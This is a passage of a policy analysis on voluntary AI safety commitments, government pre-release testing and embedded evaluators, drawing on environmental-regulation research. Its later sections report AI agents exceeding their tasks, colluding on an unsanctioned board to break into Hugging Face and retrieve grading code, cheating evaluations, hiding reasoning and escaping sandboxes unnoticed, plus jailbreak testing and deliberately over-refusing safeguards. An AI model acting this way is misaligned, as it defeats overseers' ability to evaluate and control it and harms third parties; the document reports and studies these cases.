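It is much harder to tell whether members improved more than they would have anyway, and the usual comparison with non-members can't fully settle this. A threatened law normally covers a whole industry, so it gives non-members a reason to clean up too. Suppose companies would cut pollution by 10% without any threat, but under a threat non-members cut it by 30% and members by 32%. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 2 percentage points for the programme, although the threat added at least 20 points to the cuts.

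*Evaluating the effectiveness of EPA voluntary programs* studied the Strategic Goals Program for American metal finishers partly because the regulatory threat behind it seemed credible. Yet joining led to little additional reduction in emissions, according to Zhang and Khanna's summary of the published research. The programme may have been merely symbolic, or metal finishers may have responded to the threat whether or not they signed up. Both could be true, in which case the threat would have worked without the programme.

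Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) found that members of Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative, another voluntary programme for toxic emissions, cut the air pollutants covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-members did. This fits the idea that voluntary programmes work best alongside existing law.

Researchers can measure the effect of the threat itself only by comparing places or periods in which it was stronger or weaker. Innes and Sam, like Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, use membership of an environmental group as a proxy for the threat, in this case the Sierra Club. After they allowed for participation in 33/50, companies in states with 10% more members per person released roughly 3% less pollution. The estimate barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance, and other differences between states with many environmentalists and states with few could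 also explain it.

Binding rules that have not yet taken effect offer cleaner evidence. Fraas and Egorenkov (2018), in *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, examined five of the most expensive air-toxics rules the EPA issued in the 1990s. Printing and publishing plants, and pulp and paper plants, made important reductions in emissions after the EPA published the final rule but before they had to comply. They were responding to a published requirement with a deadline, which is a much firmer threat than the possibility of a law.

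In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) conclude that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on community pressure and the background threat of regulation. Even so, the studies that detect an effect generally find a small one. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer conclude from case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan that deep cuts in pollution require compulsory measures.

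These reviews only partly support the case for threats. A threat seems to help, but joining a programme usually adds little to its effect. The small gains also count somewhat against the sceptics, most of whom would expect even less from compliance purely for show.

### Monitoring, penalties and the better results

The most encouraging evidence for voluntary programmes comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires independent verification. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* covers thousands of American factories and finds that the standard attracted companies with better environmental records, and that they improved further after adopting it. Earlier evaluations of programmes without verification had found neither effect, so the paper suggests that verification may explain the difference.

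*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes how Responsible Care began requiring members in 2005 to get certified by an independent third party. If the lack of certification had been the programme's main problem, emissions should then have fallen. But Zhang and Khanna cite 2019 research that found the programme still ineffective, and found that certification may even have increased members' emissions. This counts against King's more optimistic view that the programme came to fulfil its promise, at least on pollution.

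An auditor can confirm that a company follows a procedure without showing that the procedure reduces pollution. The outside auditors in the September 2026 accord could have the same limitation. If they mainly check whether a company's internal controls exist, the Responsible Care results give little reason to expect safer models.

Neither 33/50 nor the early Responsible Care punished members that did nothing, yet the evidence for 33/50 is more favourable. This is probably because the EPA ran 33/50 and could still penalise companies outside the programme, by inspecting any factory and enforcing the Clean Air Act there. The trade association that ran Responsible Care had no such powers.

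Meta-analyses have increasingly examined programme design. *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, a dissertation that includes a meta-analysis, finds that differences in design can explain why twenty years of research reached such different conclusions. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) uses 103 studies of 23 programmes to examine how the rigour of a programme's rules affects its members' performance.

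Tashman, Flankova and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* that a programme's strictness affects how expensive it is to adopt, as well as how effective and legitimate it is. A programme that is easy to join may fill up with members that do nothing, while a demanding one may attract only companies that were already clean. A threat of regulation could help most by making a demanding programme worth joining for companies that would otherwise stay away. Few of these studies directly test a demanding programme combined with such a threat.

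### AI has no emissions register

Researchers could debate 33/50 productively because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals, in the same units, from before the programme began. Voluntary reports would have been much less useful. Vidovic and Khanna chose the compulsory data partly because other economists had found that companies that voluntarily reported greenhouse gas cuts to the government did so selectively, and that the cuts might be just greenwash.

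AI risk has no such measure. The government sees test results mainly from developers that take part, and publishes little about those results. Nobody recorded comparable figures for every developer before the first agreements in August 2024, so there is no equivalent of the 1988 baseline. As with the European carmakers, researchers have few non-participants to compare with participants. They also have no agreed test like the one for exhaust fumes.

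Harm from AI is also harder to count than pollution. A factory releases some quantity of a chemical every year, and less is usually better. Much of the concern about AI is about rare disasters. If a developer goes three years without one, its record alone isn't enough to tell whether it has good safeguards or has been lucky.

We therefore can't use the percentages from pollution studies to estimate how much safer voluntary review makes AI models. The evidence about companies' behaviour applies better to AI: companies with a record of trouble may join in the hope of leniency, late joiners may do less, and a shared target lets members leave the work to others.

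Testers could build a rough comparison group, at least for cyber capability. Open models fall outside the White House framework, so CAISI could give them the same tests as the models developers submit. It could then repeat the tests on later versions to see whether weaknesses disappear faster in reviewed models. The two groups would still differ in ways unrelated to review. Users can strip the safeguards from open models, and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers outside American jurisdiction.

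## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary safety promises

AI has no equivalent of an emissions register, so researchers judge developers mainly by comparing their public promises with what they have since published. Most of this work concerns promises that companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leading developers have kept many of the easier promises, but several have loosened the most demanding ones.

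### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises included red-teaming (having testers try to make a model misbehave), labelling AI-generated images and audio, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

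*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive audit. The researchers used the commitments' own wording to write 30 yes-or-no tests, then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

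The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another. The averages differ because Palantir gets zero in the text but full marks in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Scores were also low for red-teaming (35%) and for rewarding people who report flaws (34%). Companies scored best on labelling, at 92%, but half of them passed those tests without doing anything because they made no models that produce images or audio.

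A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may still have had strong security. The companies had promised to guard their weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Early joiners also did more than late ones among the American electric utilities. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, much of the gap is a selection effect, and a high score is weak evidence that signing changed what a company did.

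The September 2026 accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It should be easier to check, and the signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### The Seoul commitments

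The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed developers to more. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Signatories would assess a model's risks before deploying it and set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said formal regulation would have to back them up.

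Twelve of the 20 companies published a safety framework, the document that sets out these thresholds and procedures. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists six that published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. So eight companies did not meet the agreement's simplest requirement, which was to produce this document. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework by the summer of 2026.

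*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better using provisions already published.

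Companies were particularly weak on risk thresholds, although these were central to the Seoul agreement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, which makes it hard to prove that a company has broken its promise.

The clearest breach involves xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. The company had committed to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

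In a milder case of late testing, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after it was in broad use inside the company. The Seoul promise was to assess risks before deployment, and it is debatable whether deployment includes internal use.

### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest regular assessment of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

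In the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Meta got a D, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D. Meta's grade had since risen, while the other two had fallen. But xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey, so some of its fall may reflect the missing answers rather than worse practice. The panel had other grounds for its low marks, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

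A public scorecard measures disclosure better than it measures risk. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies' frameworks say, so they gave xAI 75% for its promises to tell the public about risks, level with the best companies, even though they also report that xAI released Grok 4 without the promised results. For the same reason, they ranked Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, the reverse of the order in the Future of Life Institute's index, which also covers research and testing. They also note that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

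Scorecards can penalize openness. OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside testing related to internal use, and the institute's report criticizes what it disclosed. A company that tested just as late but did not disclose it would have avoided that criticism.

### Safety policies that now require less

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text.

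That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If we include them, companies added or strengthened about 250 commitments and weakened or dropped 230. But every commitment counts equally in these totals, and a new promise to publish a report matters less than a dropped promise to stop developing a dangerous model.

The companies' explanations were a poor guide to what had changed. Across the eight revisions they explained, companies did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings, though the gap nearly disappears if general mentions count. xAI explained none of its four revisions. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and personally reviewed the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently, which matters because Anthropic is one of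 the companies in the study.

The companies' most serious retreat has been from their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop on their own if a model came too close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting alternative.

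Anthropic loosened its pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments and separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. According to the institute, the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.

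A reasonable argument for these conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may hand its lead to a careless one. But if every developer is allowed to relax its safeguards to match the least careful, the promises give little protection during a race, when they matter most.

Companies gave less explanation for some other changes:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version | Company's explanation |
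|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Refers only to "historical rates" | Said it had "sharpened" its capability levels |
| OpenAI | To keep enabling outside research and government access | An optional clause on third-party evaluation | Not among the 12 listed changes |
| xAI | To have outsiders test its safeguards | Replaced | None |

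OpenAI's practice here was better than its wording, because it kept giving CAISI access to its models. Some of the other changes may be sensible corrections to early drafts. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat unless companies list their changes and explain them.

### Promises that companies kept or exceeded

OpenAI and Anthropic passed every test that Wang and colleagues set for red-teaming and information sharing. They arguably did more on information sharing than they had promised, because the 2023 text asked companies only to "work toward" sharing information with governments, and these two signed the August 2024 testing agreements. None of the other 14 signatories passed the information-sharing test.

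Some revisions made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's most recent revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta added 57 commitments in 2026. One is to publish a description of how its models should behave, for instance that they should accept being shut down, along with tests of whether they do. It will take time to see whether Meta follows through.

Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its seven policy revisions so that readers can see every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the copy marked all five significant changes. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision.

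### Whether the background threat explains the record

If the threat of legislation holds companies to their promises, the promises should last longer when legislation looks likely. In the United States, that threat weakened in January 2025, when the new administration revoked earlier federal safety requirements, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes. It grew again with California's law on frontier AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Half of the revisions Zhu traced came before that date and half after.

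| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them | 78% | 72% |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |
| Share of changes that the company's explanation did not clearly identify (where it gave one) | 60% | 67% |

Companies weakened existing commitments at nearly the same rate in both periods, and the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. But they added more than twice as many new commitments in the second period. Meta made almost half of the 2026 additions, though the number still rises if Meta is excluded. The Future of Life Institute similarly observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, while four of those five were retreating from their pledges to pause.

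This is roughly what the bargaining theory predicts. Officials can easily check whether a framework exists and covers the required subjects, so a threat should produce longer documents. A pledge to pause is expensive to keep, and nobody can test it until there is an emergency. The law may have encouraged some of the weakening. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to avoid firm promises.

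However, the threat of government coercion was not always low before 2026. Anthropic made its first major revision in October 2024, when President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and 82% of its changes to existing commitments weakened them. That share was also high in OpenAI's 2025 revision (94%), made after the federal threat had faded, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 (93%), written after California's law took effect.

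Comparing companies gives somewhat more support to the idea that exposure to government matters. Nine of the 11 American signatories of the Seoul commitments published a framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. None of the three Chinese signatories did. But the American group includes most of the leading developers, whose employees and customers were asking about safety. Several had also started writing frameworks before Seoul, and the threat of federal action was fading as the deadline arrived.

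Doing business with the government doesn't predict good behaviour either. Palantir and Scale AI work extensively for American agencies, and both scored below average on the White House commitments. That is a weak test, since several of the promises make little sense for companies that mostly don't develop their own frontier models. Comparisons of this kind also can't establish causes, because only about 30 companies signed one or both agreements, and the political climate changed several times in three years while the technology changed quickly.

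A government may also want a company to drop a safety promise. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use and sought defence work, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

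## What pre-release testing by governments has found and changed

Cases in which government testers found a flaw and the developer fixed it show more about whether testing makes models safer than a company's published promises do. The best-documented cases date from 2025, and the fullest account of them comes from OpenAI, whose products the governments were testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the testing with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, but leaves the details to the companies' blog posts.

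### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. This helped the team learn how the system worked before they attacked the version OpenAI released in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and posed as the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

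CAISI at first concluded that the flaws were useless to attackers, and found otherwise only after further analysis. A team with only a few days to test might well have recorded them as harmless. CAISI also found them in a product already on the market, so a review that ended at launch would probably have missed them.

### Three months of testing in Britain

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer, beginning in May 2025 and continuing through the release of GPT-5 in August. The testers probed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules.

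OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI's testers could also read the reasoning written by the AI models that monitor users. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests so that UK AISI could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again.

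UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities and described them in detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous material. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

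More than a dozen reports in about three months is roughly one a week. At that rate, a reviewer would file about four in the 30 days the American order allows, and would have little time to check the fixes.

### How much would have happened anyway

OpenAI did fix the flaws, but it might have fixed some of them without the testers. CAISI spared users a week of exposure if OpenAI's own staff would have found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent a week later, and much more if an attacker would have found them first. OpenAI says that finding the flaws took new methods, which suggests that its staff would not have found them soon, though the company also has reason to praise a government partner.

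The British case is similar. OpenAI says its biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, some of which might have revealed the same problems. Because UK AISI had information and access that attackers lack, some of the failures it found would have been very hard for anyone else to reach.

Published successes are also a selected sample, because a company has little reason to publicize a flaw it decided not to fix. Without a full list of what testers reported, outsiders can't tell how often developers declined to act.

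UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides a broader measure, drawing on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers could still get round every system's safeguards, and protection varied between companies. The increase is good evidence that safeguards improved but weaker evidence that government testing improved them, because developers changed much else between generations.

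OpenAI made its 2025 fixes after the threat of federal regulation had faded, so testers can help a willing company without that threat. The 2025 cases are a poor guide to what testers would learn from a company that gives them access out of fear.

### Time, money and scope

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements, on a small budget. It has published few of the results, so for most of the evaluations outsiders don't know whether the testers found anything.

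Early access doesn't guarantee enough time for testing. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and candidates for the final release. It named the American and British institutes and METR among the bodies it worked with. But METR complained that it had relatively little time to test o3, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release isn't enough to manage its risks. In June 2026, a bypass of Fable's safeguards came to light after Fable had been through its review.

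The American order covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not prompt the kind of testing UK AISI did on biological safeguards. CAISI can still do such testing under its separate agreements, and has evaluated OpenAI's models for chemical and biological risks.

Excluding open models limits what review can achieve, even on cyber risk. UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even if reviewers made a closed model's safeguards perfect, attackers could download a similarly capable open model several months later and remove any safeguards it had. For this kind of risk, review mainly gives defenders time to repair their systems, which is a good argument for the order's trusted-partner phase.

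Running the tests has also proved risky. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluations around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designed them.

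Models can also cheat on tests, and that possibility makes their scores less informative. In one cyber evaluation, UK AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known incident of 2026 happened during OpenAI's own testing of its agents. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main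 motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

A government review shortly before launch could not have prevented this break-in. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests whether models deceive their developers, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The break-in happened much earlier in development, before the final version that outside testers usually receive. A pre-launch reviewer might have reported that the model was good at hacking, but only after the break-in.

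The danger depended on OpenAI's procedures as well as on the model. Someone testing a finished model can't easily tell whether the developer isolates its agents properly, watches all of them or reacts when they misbehave. The tests in Section 3 of the American order are even less suited to detecting such a danger, because they measure how well a model performs cyber tasks, and the problem at OpenAI was what agents did without being asked.

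Earlier testing would help with part of this, but officials have discouraged companies from submitting early versions. As a result, the developer may have been using a model internally for weeks by the time government review starts.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and tries to stop it before it does harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports from the institute's pre-release tests that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

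One problem is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

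UK AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor in this test had access only to the model's actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

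The British review has added to public knowledge, because pre-release access produced these findings and outsiders can read them. But no developer can fix this kind of problem in one business day. The trend also makes review less reliable. UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, so a model that does well in a test might do worse once it is in use.

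### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers now let outside evaluators work on their premises, where they can see training and internal use as well as the finished model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named as evaluators Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

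The terms differ a good deal. METR's terms at Anthropic are in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The main sources for the terms at OpenAI are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

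| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
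| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks each redaction is justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value of such access and its limits. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds that the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Few companies would volunteer that about themselves, so METR's right to publish is valuable.

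However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The categories Anthropic described in October are much narrower, so later reports should show whether the new terms make a difference. Redaction had been a smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from some exceptions that METR noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

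OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it much more restrictive than that promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations.

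The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

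*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for flaws that attackers could exploit, as long as the delay has a limit.

These organizations also differ in how independent they are. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and its funders include UK AISI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Critics still worry about conflicts of interest like those in financial auditing. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

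Unlike CAISI, even the restricted evaluators have a stated right to tell the public what they found and what the company made them leave out. But government testers can work with classified information, and the government has the power to act on what they learn.

### Telling a real gain from a ritual

Embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The same is true of government review. Outsiders can learn about access and resources from published terms and budgets, but they need other evidence to tell whether the findings influence what a company does.

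A dated record of findings and fixes would be a good start. It could list each flaw in general terms, along with how serious testers thought it was, when they reported it and whether the fix passed a retest. OpenAI's account of its work with UK AISI shows that such a record need not help attackers. The record would also have to include flaws that the developer did not fix, or it would have the same bias as the blog posts.

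Repairs can be superficial, because a developer can block the attacks testers report without fixing the underlying weakness. Testers could check for this by withholding some attacks. Suppose UK AISI finds 20 ways past a prototype's safeguards and tells the developer about 10. If the next version blocks nine of those but only two of the other 10, the developer has mostly patched the reported attacks. UK AISI should then report the attacks it withheld before launch, so that withholding them doesn't put users at risk.

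A delayed launch is strong evidence if a finding caused it, since delay is expensive. The 2026 cases are hard to interpret. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, but nobody has published a finding that explains why. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay, so the delay can't count as a result of review.

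Comparing reviewed models with unreviewed ones would show whether safeguards improve faster under review. Open models are an imperfect comparison group, and comparing safeguards within a single company might work better. UK AISI could randomly choose which of a developer's safeguards to test this quarter and which to leave until the next, then attack all of them at the end of this quarter. If the tested safeguards held up much better, the testing would probably be why.

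A review that finds no flaws may mean that the model is safe or that the tests are weak. A developer could check which by planting flaws in a test version and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found only two out of ten, a clean result on the real model would be weak evidence that it is safe.

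## How companies responded when the United States restricted Anthropic's models in 2026

The United States has fully carried out the threat behind voluntary review only once, when it restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026. If threats make developers join reviews, build safer models or admit more problems, there should be some evidence of this in the months that followed. The evidence is hard to interpret because Anthropic and most of its competitors were already cooperating with government testers.

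### A dispute that was already in court

Anthropic's trouble with the government began before the restricted models existed. In March 2026, the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, attributes the designation to the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Around the same time, officials proposed contract terms that would let agencies use any AI tool they bought as they chose. The case over the designation was still open in the summer, when the law firm HSF Kramer expected it to end by autumn.

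Other officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic was also advising several departments on what became the June executive order. Part of the government was treating the company as a security risk while other parts were testing its models and asking for its help. Competitors could reasonably wonder whether the June controls were a response to a flaw in a model or to the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

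### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It released Mythos 5, which its launch post describes as an upgrade to that model, together with Fable 5 on 9 June. HSF Kramer instead dates Mythos 5 to April. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models for cyber defence.

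Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards and, to leave a margin for error, set them to refuse many harmless requests. It warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

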